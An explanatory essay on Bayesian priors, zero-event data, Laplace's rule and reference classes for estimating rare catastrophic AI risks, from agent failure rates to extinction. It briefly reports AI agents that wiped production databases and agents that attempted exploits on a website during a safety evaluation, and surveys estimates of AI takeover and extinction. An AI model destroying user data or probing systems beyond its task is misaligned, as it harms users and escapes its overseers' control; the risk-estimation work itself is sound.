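# Priors and Indirect Estimates for Rare Catastrophic Risks from AI

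## What is being estimated and how evidence changes an estimate

Several numbers that matter in AI safety describe events that are rare or have never happened. They include how often an AI agent destroys data its user wanted to keep, how many accidents with dozens of deaths AI will cause in a decade, and how likely advanced AI is to end in a catastrophe for humanity. Insurers and engineers estimate everyday risks by counting past cases. When there are few or no cases to count, an estimate depends heavily on what the estimator assumed before seeing any data. Statisticians call the unknown number a parameter. A prior is the starting assumption, written as a probability for each value the parameter might have. The rule for revising a prior in light of data goes back to Thomas Bayes in the eighteenth century, and it is easy to calculate once the prior and the data have been chosen, which is the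 hard part.

### Three kinds of parameter

A failure rate per use is the chance that a system does a specified bad thing on a single occasion, such as a coding agent deleting a live database while working on something else. Daniel Atherton edits the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of harms and near harms from deployed AI. Atherton's *AI Incident Roundup* (2026) lists one agent that reportedly wiped a company's production database and its snapshots, and another that reportedly did similar damage during a routine task in a test environment. Calculating a failure rate also requires the number of tasks that went well. A developer can get that number by running the agent on thousands of test tasks, each of which adds a little information.

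A yearly rate of harms is the number of events per year above a certain size, which must be defined exactly. In Harvard Gazette's *Is it already too late to reduce catastrophic AI risk?* (2026), the computer scientist Stephen Casper defines a major AI-enabled terrorism event as one with more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. He and his co-authors took these thresholds from certain laws on frontier AI. The survey in Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* covered any AI-driven event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage. The two money thresholds differ a hundredfold and only Casper's definition requires terrorism, so a rate estimated under one definition doesn't apply to the other. Under either definition, each passing year adds one observation for estimating the rate.

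The one-off chance that advanced AI ends in catastrophe has no long-run frequency behind it, because history runs only once. The Forecasting Research Institute defined such a catastrophe for its panel as an event, directly caused by AI, that kills over a tenth of the world's population within five years. Writing in the *Financial Times* in September 2026, the economist Tim Harford recalls the psychologist Philip Tetlock's recipe for honest forecasting, which is to forecast something measurable, set a deadline and wait. Harford remarks that waiting is not a satisfactory test when the prediction is the death of everyone. Years without a catastrophe are also weak evidence about the one-off chance if the danger lies in systems that nobody has yet built. Repeated trials inform estimates of the failure rate per use and the yearly rate of harms, but there are none for the one-off chance, so any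 evidence about it has to come from arguments or from other quantities.

### Bayes' rule in a small example

Suppose a tester knows that a coding agent destroys data either once in 1,000 tasks or once in 100. Based on experience with earlier agents, she assigns a prior probability of 10% to the worse rate. She then runs 200 tasks, and the agent destroys data in two of them.

Next she needs the likelihood, the probability of exactly these data under each possible value of the parameter. With a rate of 1 in 100, two failures in 200 tasks have a probability of about 0.272. With a rate of 1 in 1,000 the figure is about 0.0163. Bayes' rule tells her to multiply each prior probability by its likelihood and rescale so that the results add up to one:

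- worse rate: 0.10 × 0.272 = 0.0272
- better rate: 0.90 × 0.0163 = 0.0147
- probability of the worse rate after the test: 0.0272 / (0.0272 + 0.0147) ≈ 65%

The revised distribution, 65% on the worse rate and 35% on the better, is the posterior. A colleague who had put 1% on the worse rate before the test, instead of 10%, would put only 14% on it afterward. The test multiplied the odds on the worse rate by about 17 for both of them, and they still disagree because their priors were different.

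### Counted trials and events over time

Real failure rates can take any value between 0 and 1, so the prior has to be a curve. For counted trials, the usual choice is the Beta distribution, whose height at a failure rate θ is proportional to θ^(a−1) × (1−θ)^(b−1), where a and b set its shape. The likelihood of k failures in n independent trials is proportional to θ^k × (1−θ)^(n−k). Multiplying the two adds the exponents, so the posterior is also a Beta distribution, with k added to a and the number of successes, n−k, added to b.

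The counterpart for events over time is the Gamma distribution, whose height at a yearly rate λ is proportional to λ^(α−1) × e^(−βλ). If events arrive independently at a constant rate, the update is just as simple.

| | Counted trials | Events over time |
|---|---|---|
| Parameter | θ, chance of failure per use | λ, events per year |
| Prior | Beta(a, b) | Gamma(α, β) |
| Prior mean | a / (a + b) | α / β |
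| Data | k failures in n trials | k events in t years |
| Posterior | Beta(a + k, b + n − k) | Gamma(α + k, β + t) |
| Posterior mean | (a + k) / (a + b + n) | (α + k) / (β + t) |
| What the prior is worth | a failures and b successes | α events in β years |

A beta prior enters the calculation exactly as real data do, so a Beta(1, 999) prior amounts to having already watched 1,000 tasks and seen one failure. These imagined results are called virtual observations. Someone with that prior who sees two failures in 200 real tasks ends with a mean of 3/1,200, or 0.25%, though the agent failed on 1% of the tasks in the test. With a Beta(1, 9) prior, equivalent to only ten tasks, the same test gives 3/210, or about 1.4%. Virtual observations are also a reasonable check on overconfidence, because anyone who proposes the Beta(1, 999) prior should be able to say what they know about the agent that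 is as informative as 1,000 trials.

When large harms are rare, a single event can change the estimated yearly rate substantially. For example, a prior worth half an event in ten years (an invented figure) can be updated on four years of data, roughly the time since the release of ChatGPT. Entering zero for AI events with more than 50 deaths would need a comment, because the AI Incident Database includes, as *Incident 1492*, the US missile strike of 28 February 2026 on a primary school in Minab, Iran. The strike killed at least 150 people in a campaign whose planners used an AI-enabled targeting system. If the strike is counted, the posterior mean is 1.5/14, or about 0.11 events a year. If it is not, the mean is 0.5/14, or about 0.04. The chance of at least one event in the next T years is 1 − (β/(β+T))^α, where α is the posterior event count (1.5 or 0.5) and β is the posterior number of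 years (14). Over ten years, that chance is 55% with the strike and 24% without it.

Whether the Minab school strike belongs in the count is contested. *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) cites officials who said an unreleased Pentagon investigation found that overreliance on AI was one of several causes, along with outdated intelligence and rushed planning. The sources in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) had blamed people. *How an AI-assisted 'Kill Chain' led to the Minab school strike* (The New Indian Express) points out that the available reporting does not establish that an AI system decided on the target by itself. The strike would probably count toward a rate of events to which AI contributed, but it would not count toward a rate of events that AI caused on its own. The estimator has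 to choose between these rates before counting events.

Both models also assume that the rate is constant. For a rate per calendar year, this is a rough assumption at best, because use of AI is growing and the systems change every few months. Measuring t in units of use, such as miles driven or tasks completed, accounts for the growth but not for the changes in the systems.

### Uncertainty about the parameter and chance in the outcome

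The tester who saw two failures should put the probability that the agent fails on the next task at 0.65 × 1/100 + 0.35 × 1/1,000, or just under 0.7%. Part of the uncertainty in that figure comes from not knowing the agent's true failure rate, and more testing would reduce it. The rest is chance, which testing can't reduce, because even an agent with a known failure rate of 1 in 100 fails on some tasks and not on others.

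The average failure rate is enough to estimate the chance of failure on one task, but not over 1,000 tasks. If the rate were known to be just under 0.7%, the chance of completing all 1,000 without a failure would be about 0.1%. The tester's actual estimate is 13%, because she thinks there is a 35% chance that she has the safer agent, which would complete 1,000 tasks without a failure 37% of the time. Using only the average would make her estimate too low by a factor of more than 100.

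Two forecasters can both put the chance of an AI catastrophe at about 5% but have reason to respond differently to new evidence. One may think the chance is near 5% however AI develops. The other may give a 10% chance to a world in which catastrophe is as likely as not, and think it nearly impossible otherwise. They would accept the same bets today, but good evidence about which world they live in should move the second forecaster towards 50% or zero and hardly move the first. Much of the uncertainty about AI comes from not knowing which world we are in. Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, trace this partly to the lack of historical data and partly to how AI systems are made. Developers train them to fit data, and no one has a full blueprint of their internal logic.

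### Direct and indirect estimates

A direct estimate of a parameter comes from its own event record or from a judgement about the parameter itself. The Gamma calculation above is a direct estimate, and so is the median expert forecast from the Forecasting Research Institute, which gave a 62% probability to an AI-driven event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage before the end of 2050. That probability corresponds to about 0.04 events a year at a constant rate.

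An indirect estimate computes the parameter from other quantities, using a stated model that links them. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that ten groups a year attempt a mass-casualty attack with AI help, the AI supplies something essential in 5% of the attempts, and 2% of those succeed. Multiplying these numbers gives 0.01 successful attacks a year. Touzet and colleagues recommend building estimates in roughly this way, first laying out the causal steps from a hazard to a harm and then assigning likelihoods and severities to them. Each input can have its own record and prior, which helps when the parameter itself has almost no record. But the method also assumes that the model includes every path to harm, and good data on the inputs can't make up for a path it omits.

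### The data at the end of 2026

Incident records are the most visible source of evidence. By mid-November 2026, the numbering in the AI Incident Database had reached 1828. The newest entry was a case in which AI agents attempted exploits on a research organisation's website during a safety evaluation. The OECD's monitor, which collects news reports automatically, held about 17,600 incidents and hazards in September. This roughly tenfold gap shows how much the totals depend on the method of collection.

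Growth in the totals is also hard to interpret. According to Booth (2026), reports of AI incidents rose by 50% a year from 2022 to 2024, and the first ten months of 2025 had already passed the total for 2024. The rise could reflect more harm or more reporters looking for it, and the OECD notes that incidents have fallen as a share of all AI news. The database added 109 records between February and April 2026 and 148 in the following three months, but Atherton (2026), in the *AI Incident Roundup* for May to July, warns against treating clusters of records as frequencies. One cluster came from Kosovo because he had decided to search the local press there and work backwards. Such records show that a type of failure occurs, but not how often it occurs per use, because they don't include the number of uses. They should be more complete for very large events, since the press seldom misses a disaster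 with 50 deaths, although it may miss AI's part in it.

In a capability test, the tester knows the number of trials, so a Beta model applies directly, but only to the conditions of the test. Touzet and colleagues stress that a capability score is an input to a risk model, not a measure of risk, because it leaves out who would misuse the system, against what target and by which route.

The one-off chance of catastrophe can still be estimated from expert forecasts. The Forecasting Research Institute surveyed its panel between 19 May and 10 June 2026. The median expert gave a 2% chance of an AI catastrophe that kills more than 10% of humanity by 2100 if AI progress is slow, and a 10% chance if it is rapid. Tetlock and others have also had AI systems forecast such losses, and Harford reports that the resulting estimate for the death of about a billion people by 2050 was under 5%. Astral Codex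 Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* argues that AI forecasters now equal or beat the best humans on ordinary questions, but it is still unclear how far that skill carries over to unusual ones.

The surveys' estimates are hard to reconcile. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* surveyed 272 experts over three rounds in late 2025. They judged 18 of 24 risks more than 10% likely to have catastrophic outcomes by 2030 under business as usual, with more than a million deaths or $100 billion in losses given as examples of catastrophic. If those risks were independent, the chance of at least one such outcome would exceed 80%. The Forecasting Research Institute's panel gave a 25% chance that a major harm event would happen by 2031, given that one happens by 2050. Multiplying this by the 62% chance of such an event by 2050 gives roughly 16%, even though the event's threshold for deaths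 is much lower. Heavy overlap among the 18 risks could explain part of the gap, as could losses spread over many small cases rather than caused by a single event.

AI as Normal Technology's *AI existential risk probabilities are (still) too unreliable to inform policy* argues that forecasts of AI extinction, unlike almost all other quantitative forecasts, come from no validated model or method. That is a good reason not to enter them in the formulas as data. Forecasts from two hundred experts who have read the same arguments also shouldn't be counted as two hundred independent trials. They can still serve as a prior if whoever uses them states how many virtual observations they count as.

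## Estimating from no events at all

Suppose a coding agent finishes 100 test tasks without destroying any data. This is zero-event data, a record of trials or time in which the event of interest has not occurred. The observed failure rate is zero, but the true rate may well be higher. An agent that destroys data in one of every 200 tasks on average has a 61% chance of finishing 100 tasks without a failure. Any estimate above zero therefore depends on the prior, and a longer record without failures reduces that dependence less than one might expect.

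### The estimate after a clean record

The update for counted trials adds the successes to b, so after n tasks without a failure a Beta(a, b) prior becomes a Beta(a, b+n) posterior. Its mean, the estimated chance of failure on the next task, is

a / (a + b + n)

The test adds n successes to the denominator and nothing to the numerator, so the only failures in the formula are the virtual ones from the analyst's prior. *Bayesian Estimation and Regularization Techniques in Categorical Data Analysis* (2025) describes such estimates as weighted averages of the observed frequency and prior information. Here the observed frequency is zero, so the estimate is the prior mean, a/(a+b), times its weight, (a+b)/(a+b+n).

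The table compares three priors. The uniform prior, Beta(1, 1), makes every rate between 0 and 1 equally probable. The Jeffreys prior, Beta(0.5, 0.5), comes from the geophysicist Harold Jeffreys and puts extra weight near 0 and 1. Beta(0.01, 1) would suit an analyst who is nearly sure from the start that failures are very rare.

| Prior | Mean before the test | After 100 clean tasks | After 1,000 clean tasks | After 1,000 tasks with one failure |
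|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform, Beta(1, 1) | 50% | 0.98% | 0.10% | 0.20% |
| Jeffreys, Beta(0.5, 0.5) | 50% | 0.50% | 0.05% | 0.15% |
| Beta(0.01, 1) | 1% | 0.01% | 0.001% | 0.10% |

Between 100 and 1,000 clean tasks every estimate falls about tenfold, but the ratios between the analysts hardly move. For two priors with parameters a₁, b₁ and a₂, b₂, the ratio of the estimates is

(a₁ / a₂) × (a₂ + b₂ + n) / (a₁ + b₁ + n)

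As n grows, the second factor approaches 1, so the ratio approaches a₁/a₂. The uniform and Jeffreys priors have the same mean before the test, but as clean tasks accumulate, the estimate from the uniform prior approaches twice the estimate from the Jeffreys prior. The estimate from the uniform prior is 50 times as high as the one from Beta(0.01, 1) before the test, 99 times as high after 100 clean tasks, and 99.9 times as high after 1,000.

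The analysts' estimates do get closer in absolute terms as clean tasks accumulate, and for some decisions that is enough. If a company will release the agent once its estimated failure rate falls to 1 in 10,000, all the analysts will eventually agree to the release, but they will disagree about how much testing it takes. The analyst with the Beta(0.01, 1) prior needs 99 clean tasks, the one with the Jeffreys prior needs 4,999, and the one with the uniform prior needs 9,998. The ratio between their estimates also matters when use grows along with testing. After 1,000 clean tasks, the expected number of failures in the next ten million tasks is about 10,000 with the uniform prior and about 100 with Beta(0.01, 1).

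A single failure changes the numerator to a + 1 and shrinks the hundredfold disagreement to a factor of two. In most statistical problems, posteriors from different priors converge in this way as data accumulate. *The Bernstein-von Mises theorem and nonregular models* (2012) gives the formal exception, which arises when the true value lies on the boundary of the possible range, as with a failure rate of exactly zero. The limiting posterior can then depend on an exponent that describes the prior near that boundary, and for a Beta prior this exponent is a. If the true rate is above zero, failures eventually occur and the analysts' estimates converge, but at a rate of one in a million they may have to wait a million tasks for a failure.

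### The rule of three

A popular way to avoid choosing a prior is to report an upper bound on the failure rate. The bound is the rate θ at which n tasks would still have a 5% chance of producing no failures, so (1−θ)^n = 0.05. Since ln 0.05 is almost exactly −3, θ is close to 3/n, which is about 3% after 100 tasks without a failure and 0.3% after 1,000. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, urged surgeons to remember this "rule of three" whenever they read of a complication rate of zero, and gave it for samples of more than 30 patients.

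Reading the rule as a 95% probability that the true rate lies below 3/n requires a prior. Tuyl, Gerlach and Mengersen (2009), in *The Rule of Three, its Variants and Extensions*, found that only two of the common default priors agree with the rule: the uniform prior and one proposed by the statistician Arnold Zellner. After 100 tasks with no events, the rate has a 95% chance of being below 2.9% under the uniform prior and below 1.9% under the Jeffreys prior. Under a Beta(0.01, 1) prior, the bound is 0.003%. This is lower than the posterior mean of 0.01% because most of that mean comes from a small chance of much higher rates.

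Tuyl and colleagues also correct a common extension of the rule. After n trials without an event, some users treat three as a 95% upper limit on the number of events in the next n trials. With a uniform prior and a large n, the chances of zero, one, two and three events in those next trials are about 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/16. The chance of three or fewer is therefore about 93.75%, slightly below 95%, so Tuyl and colleagues suggest a limit of four instead.

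An upper bound that looks cautious can also make a later calculation less cautious. Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002), in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems*, describe the case of Casey, the newborn daughter of one of the three. She was the first baby to test positive in an experimental screening program for rare metabolic disorders, after about 13,000 correct negatives. To judge whether she was ill, her parents needed the test's false-positive rate, but the program had recorded no false positives. The rule of three gives an upper bound of 0.023%. With a prevalence of 1 in 250,000 and a test that almost never misses a case, that rate implies a 1.8% chance that Casey had the disorder. The three statisticians instead used a Beta(1, 999) prior, based on what they knew about the test and on talks with medical experts. Its posterior mean was 1/14,000, or 0.007%, which raised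 the chance of illness to 5.3%. Overestimating the false-positive rate had made a dangerous illness look less likely. A developer would make the same mistake by using the rule of three to estimate the false-alarm rate of an AI monitor that has just raised its first alarm.

Combining several bounds creates the opposite distortion by overstating the risk. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* warns that the combined bound is more pessimistic than the stated 5% implies. If harm requires two independent safeguards to fail and neither has failed so far, then with uniform priors there is less than a 1% probability that the true chance of harm exceeds the product of their bounds. Winkler and colleagues recommend keeping the whole posterior distribution and taking from it whatever the decision requires, which in Casey's case was the mean.

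### Why no prior is neutral

The uniform prior, which looks like a fair way to express ignorance, puts 99% of the probability on failure rates above 1% and half on rates above 50%. Few people would expect such high failure rates from a product before testing it. *Rethinking Laplace's Rule of Succession* objects that a uniform prior makes a rate between 0 and 0.0001 exactly as probable as one between 0.3456 and 0.3457, even though many processes fail only in rare edge cases and it is hard to think of any that would produce a rate in the second range.

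Jeffreys derived his prior from the Fisher information, a measure of how sharply data distinguish between neighbouring values of a parameter. Analysts who use it reach the same answer whether they work with probabilities, odds or logarithms. But the prior changes with the plan of the test, so a tester who intends to run 100 tasks starts from a different prior than one who intends to continue until the first failure. The statistician Seymour Geisser rejected it for violating the likelihood principle, which requires that conclusions depend on the data and not on such intentions. He preferred the uniform prior, as *Frequentist Evaluation of Intervals Estimated for a Binomial Parameter* (2009) recounts, while John Copas criticized the uniform prior for how its intervals perform over repeated use. The choice between the two priors changes the estimate by a factor of two when there are no events,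 though it would barely matter with plenty of data on both outcomes.

Another candidate is a prior uniform in the logarithm of θ, which makes each factor of ten equally probable. This seems reasonable for someone who has no idea whether failures occur once in a hundred tasks or once in a million. However, there are infinitely many factors of ten between 1 and zero, so the analyst has to stop at a lowest possible rate, or floor. If the floor is f, the posterior mean after n clean tasks is approximately

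[1 / (n + 1)] / [ln(1/f) − (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/n)]

For n = 100 clean tasks, the numerator is 0.0099 and the sum of fractions is 5.19. With a floor of one in a million, the logarithmic term is 13.82, so the estimate is 0.0099/(13.82 − 5.19), or about 0.11%. With a floor of one in a trillion, the term is 27.63 and the estimate is about 0.04%. The analyst chose the floor only to make the calculation work, yet it changes the result by a factor of 2.6. After 1,000 clean tasks, the factor is 3.2. Such tests provide almost no evidence about the right floor, because an agent that fails once in a million tasks and one that fails once in a trillion would both almost certainly pass.

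Winkler and colleagues compared the usual default priors in a medical example in which 167 patients received a new contrast agent and none had a serious reaction. With Beta(a, a) priors, the 95% upper value for the risk ranged from almost zero to 1.8% as a varied between 0 and 1. With ten patients, the range would extend to 23.8%. They concluded that priors which disagree so much are "not really noninformative in this case". *Statistical analysis of event classification in experimental data* (2023) points out that both the uniform and the Jeffreys prior already contain information, because each assigns a specific probability to every interval of rates.

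### Haldane's prior and the possibility of never

An analyst who wants to add nothing to the data can set both virtual counts to zero. The result is Beta(0, 0), known as Haldane's prior after the biologist J. B. S. Haldane. Its height is proportional to 1/(θ(1−θ)), and the area under the curve is infinite, so it is not a true probability distribution. Statisticians call such a prior improper, but they can still use it if the data make the area under the posterior finite. If n tasks produce one failure and at least one success, that area is finite and the posterior mean is 1/n, the observed frequency.

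Under Haldane's prior, a record with no failures doesn't give a proper posterior. The posterior still rises as 1/θ as the failure rate θ approaches zero, so its area is infinite and it has no mean or upper bound. Using the formula for the mean anyway gives 0/n, which is a failure chance of zero even after a single successful task. *Statistical analysis of event classification in experimental data* explains why. Beta(ε, ε) approaches Haldane's prior as ε shrinks, and in the limit it puts probability 1/2 on a failure rate of exactly 0 and 1/2 on a rate of exactly 1. One success rules out a rate of 1, so all the probability moves to 0.

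Yearly rates have the same problem. The prior proportional to 1/λ, where λ is the number of events per year, has no finite posterior after a record without events. The Jeffreys prior for rates, preferred on the statistics blog Publishable Stuff (2014), is proportional to 1/√λ and still works when the count is zero. Its posterior mean after t years without an event is 0.5/t. In *Zero-Class Poisson for Rare-Event Studies*, Semkow (2023) found no acceptable classical treatment of detectors that record no counts and compared several Bayesian priors instead.

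The rate may be exactly zero, for example if the agent has no write access to the database. In 1932 Haldane published a calculation that allows for this, separate from the prior that bears his name. *J. B. S. Haldane's Rule of Succession* (Wagenmakers, Zabell and Gronau, 2023) retraces his reasoning. He gave probability 1/2 to the hypothesis that an exception never occurs and spread the rest uniformly over all rates. After n trials without an exception, the probability of that hypothesis rises to (n+1)/(n+2), which leaves a probability of 1/(n+2) that exceptions can occur. If they can, the probability of one on the next trial is also 1/(n+2). The overall probability of an exception on the next trial is therefore 1/(n+2)².

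When analysts disagree about whether failure is possible at all, the ratio between their estimates keeps growing as clean tasks accumulate. Haldane's estimate is 102 times lower than the estimate from a uniform prior after 100 clean tasks, and 1,002 times lower after 1,000. Even a 1% probability that failure is impossible, with the other 99% spread uniformly, lowers the estimate after 1,000 clean tasks from 0.10% to 0.009%. Jeffreys later proposed similar priors, with lumps of probability at both extremes. *Bernoulli Trials With Skewed Propensities for Certification and Validation* (2020) says that their results match the intuition of experimental scientists but calls their construction ad hoc. Anyone who uses such a prior for an AI system should have a reason, independent of the clean record, to think that failure may be impossible.

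### Laplace's rule and the choice of time unit

The estimate from the uniform prior is much older than the other defaults. In the eighteenth century, Pierre-Simon Laplace showed that after S successes in T trials, a uniform prior gives a chance of (S+1)/(T+2) that the next trial succeeds. If a "success" is a disaster and none has happened yet, S is 0 and the chance is 1/(T+2). The probability that the next m trials are also free of disaster is (T+1)/(T+m+1), so an agent that has completed 1,000 tasks without a disaster has an even chance of causing at least one in the next 1,001.

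Laplace applied the rule to the sunrise. He counted 1,826,213 days of recorded history and offered odds of 1,826,214 to one that the sun would rise the next day. Zabell (1989), in *The Rule of Succession*, points out that critics who ridiculed this usually left out Laplace's next sentence, which says the odds are incomparably greater for someone who understands what causes days and seasons. The rule was meant for people who know nothing except the record. Zabell thinks its critical weakness is its reliance on the principle of indifference, which gives equal probability to possibilities one cannot tell apart. One objection he recalls is from John Maynard Keynes, who asked whether, for people who know no Arabic, every statement in Arabic has an even chance of being true.

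Forecasters nevertheless use Laplace's rule for events without precedent. The philosopher Toby Ord presented it for this purpose at a seminar held by Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, and the forecasting group Samotsvety has applied it to a nuclear exchange between Russia and NATO. Such events have no natural unit of trial, so the estimate depends on the unit chosen. With no history at all, yearly trials give a probability of 1/2 for an event in the first year. With monthly trials, the chance of no event is 1/2 for the first month, then 2/3 for the second, 3/4 for the third and so on up to 12/13 for the twelfth. These multiply to 1/13, so the probability of an event in the first year is 12/13, or 92%. With daily trials it is 365/366.

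This is an old problem with the principle of indifference. *Decisions under Ignorance* (2023) gives an example with two options and two possible states of the world. One option pays 8 in the first state and 2 in the second, and the other pays 1 and 7. If the states are equally probable, the options average 5 and 4. If someone describes the second state as two states with the same payoffs, and again gives all states equal probability, the averages become 4 and 5, so the preferred option depends on how the states are described.

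### A rule without a time unit

Sevilla and Erdil (2022), in *A time-invariant version of Laplace's rule*, try to stop the rule's estimates from depending on the unit of time. They imagine two seismologists whose region has gone ten years without an earthquake. One treats the decade as a single trial and puts the chance of another quiet decade at 2/3. The other treats it as ten yearly trials and gets 11/21. Their estimates differ because they began with different priors. Before seeing the record, the first would have given a quiet decade a probability of 1/2, and the second 1/11.

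Sevilla and Erdil replace trials with a continuous rate λ and look for a prior that stays the same when the unit of time changes. Switching from years to months divides every rate by 12, and the only prior whose form survives all such changes is the one proportional to 1/λ. After S events in T years, the posterior is a Gamma(S, T) distribution, and the chance of no event in the next t years is

(1 + t/T)^(−S)

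When S is zero, this formula equals 1, which would rule out an event forever. This happens because of the infinite area described above. For this case, Sevilla and Erdil recommend (1 + t/T)^(−1), as though one event had occurred. They derive it in two ways. The first applies Laplace's rule to shorter and shorter trials, and the result converges to this formula. The second starts from a simplified form of Solomonoff induction, a theory that gives simpler computer programs more prior probability. Here the programs print k zeros and then switch to ones, with a prior proportional to 1/k², and the chance that a run of zeros doubles in length is again 1/2.

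The correction creates a new oddity, because a record with no events now gives the same forecast as a record with one. Sevilla and Erdil therefore add a virtual event whenever the observation period is fixed in advance, which makes the exponent −(S+1). If the period starts at the first known event, they leave the exponent at −S, because a record chosen that way always contains an event.

With no events, the rule matches a formula by the astrophysicist J. Richard Gott. If the present is a random moment in the wait for some event, the share of the wait that has passed is equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1. After T years without the event, the chance that it comes within the next t years is then t/(T+t), which equals 1 − (1+t/T)^(−1). This agreement supports the rule only where the present is like a random moment in the wait. That is doubtful for AI accidents, because people began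 asking about them soon after the systems became capable enough to cause them.

The table applies these rules to AI events with more than 50 deaths, using the four years since ChatGPT's release as the record and excluding the Minab strike. The bottom row uses the earlier prior, which is equivalent to half an event in ten years.

| Method | First year, no record yet | Next year, after four clean years | Next ten years, after four clean years |
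|---|---|---|---|
| Laplace's rule, yearly trials | 50% | 17% | 67% |
| Laplace's rule, monthly trials | 92% | 20% | 71% |
| Time-invariant rule | approaches 100% | 20% | 71% |
| Jeffreys prior for a rate | approaches 100% | 11% | 47% |
| Gamma(0.5, 10) | 5% | 3% | 24% |

Once the record covers a few years, the choice between years and months as the time unit hardly matters. The number of virtual events, α, matters much more. Any Gamma(α, 0) prior gives forecasts that don't depend on the time unit. After a period T with no events, the chance of no event in the next period t is (1 + t/T)^(−α). The time-invariant rule sets α to 1 and the Jeffreys prior sets it to 1/2, so the first gives an estimated yearly rate twice as high as the second, however long the quiet period lasts.

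Sevilla and Erdil acknowledge that the virtual event makes low rates artificially unlikely, and that the rule works poorly when we have good reason to expect a long wait. They also advise against using it when the record is much shorter than the forecast period. Applying it anyway to four years without an AI catastrophe gives a 95% chance of one by 2100, while the median expert on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel gave 2% to 10%, depending on the speed of progress. The rule's estimate is so high partly because all these rules assume that the event will happen eventually.

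Tom Davidson, in *Limitations of Laplace's rule of succession*, argues that the rule nearly always overstates the chance of unprecedented events because it leaves out what people knew at the start. The rule would have given a 50% chance of nuclear war in 1950, and the same chance that the Gherkin, a London skyscraper, would collapse in its first year. More data reduce this bias but don't remove it, and Davidson extends the criticism to the Jeffreys prior and to continuous versions of the rule. His remedy is to choose the first-year probability by looking at comparable cases. He considers the choice of starting date a lesser problem, but it can still matter a good deal. Counting from 2012, when deep learning took off, instead of from the release of ChatGPT lowers the time-invariant estimate for the next year from 20% to 7%. Where no date stands out, Davidson suggests averaging over several.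 A reader of his post also objected that a constant chance is a poor model for a technology that keeps improving.

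## Priors taken from comparable cases

To address the faults of Laplace's rule, Davidson looked at comparable cases. Forecasters call a set of such cases a reference class, and they use the frequency of the event within it as a starting estimate. This works well when the class is obvious. For example, an airline buying another aircraft of a familiar model can start from that model's accident record. Nobody has such a record for superhuman AI, so the estimate depends on which cases the analyst compares it with and how she counts them.

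### Turning a reference class into a prior

Suppose a developer needs a prior for the chance that its new coding agent destroys data on a task. The developer uses its previous agent's tasks as the reference class and finds that the agent destroyed data in 10 of 1,000 tasks (the numbers are invented). Treating these counts as virtual observations gives a Beta(10, 990) prior, with a mean of 1%.

That prior assumes that the old tasks are as informative about the new agent as its own tasks would be. If the developer doubts this, it can count each old task as less than a full observation. Counting each as a tenth gives Beta(1, 99), which has the same mean but is wider, so new data move it further. If the new agent destroys data in 50 of its first 1,000 tasks, the estimate rises to 3% with the Beta(10, 990) prior and to 4.6% with Beta(1, 99).

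Widening a prior can make it less cautious. If the new agent completes 1,000 tasks without a failure, the estimate is 0.5% with the full count but only 0.09% with the discounted one. After a clean record, the estimate depends mainly on the number of virtual failures, which the discount cut from ten to one. A developer that suspects the new agent is more dangerous than the old one should therefore raise the prior's mean as well as widen it.

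In *Semi-Informative Priors Over AI Timelines*, Davidson says a narrow prior is justified when the case in question is strongly linked to one class whose members resemble each other. If several classes seem relevant, or the members of each differ a lot, the analyst should use fewer virtual observations, which widens the prior.

### Five reference classes for extinction

In 2023, Freitas-Groff used this approach in *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover* to estimate the chance that superhuman artificial general intelligence (AGI) causes human extinction by 2070. He knew of no earlier attempt. The table shows his five classes, with the range of estimates he found in each and their weighted average.

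| Reference class | What he measured | Range over 50 years | Weighted average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newly dominant species | Share of other species that die out | 0 to 67% | 6.7% |
| Known extinction threats | Chance of extinction from asteroids, biological attacks and similar threats | 0 to 0.056% | 0.005% |
| Past inventions | Extinctions caused by inventions that could have seemed threatening | 0.61% to 6.33% | 3.9% |
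| Current AI systems | Chance of eight billion deaths, extrapolated from AI incidents | 0 to 0.10% | 0.07% |
| Product defects | Serious defects in cars, drugs and meat | almost 0 to 58.5% | 2.3% |

The estimates for newly dominant species rest mostly on what humans did to other animals. About half of all large animal species died out soon after humans arrived. If the reference class contains only humans, the estimate is 50%. Freitas-Groff also considers a class of all eight great ape species. As far as he knows, the other seven have caused no extinctions, so the average falls to 6.25%. With all 450 or so primate species in the class, it falls to 0.11%. The highest and lowest estimates differ by a factor of 450, although all three are based on the same wave of extinctions.

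Freitas-Groff also had to decide how fast an AI would act. Those extinctions took tens of thousands of years, so an AI moving at the pace of a biological species would cause almost no extinctions in its first fifty years. But if the damage depends on how much computation an intelligent being has performed, an AI could do all of it in fifty years. He gives some weight to both assumptions.

Known extinction threats are a relevant comparison if superhuman AI is seen as another proposed cause of human extinction. Freitas-Groff expects the figures for these threats to be too low for AI, because a system that pursues goals could kill every last person in a way that an accident would not. But the class contains only threats that scientists can study with data, and a more speculative threat might warrant a lower estimate.

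He has less confidence in the other classes. Few AI incidents have killed anyone, and none of the distributions he fitted to the deaths passed a goodness-of-fit test. The fits even made eight billion deaths in a single year more probable than eight billion deaths from all AI companies since 1982, a result he calls a fluke. For product defects, it is hard to decide which defects are comparable to a catastrophe. Manufacturers recall 58.5% of car models over 50 years, but a recall is far less severe than an extinction.

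Freitas-Groff combined the classes by starting from equal weights, reducing the weight of estimates that largely repeated each other, and adjusting the rest by intuition. He gave the most weight to newly dominant species, followed by known extinction threats. His arithmetic mean over all classes is about 4%, and his geometric mean, computed from odds, is about 0.03%. The two means differ greatly when estimates span many orders of magnitude. For example, the arithmetic mean of 10% and 0.001% is about 5%, while the geometric mean is about 0.1%. The arithmetic mean suits an analyst who thinks one of the classes is the right one but doesn't know which. A single very low estimate can sharply lower the geometric mean.

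He got priors from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 6, depending on how he combined and interpreted the classes. He concluded that the risk deserves concern, but that most of the classes do not support a probability of extinction above 50%. His separate estimate of the share of humanity's resources that AI would come to control was much higher, at 5% to 60%.

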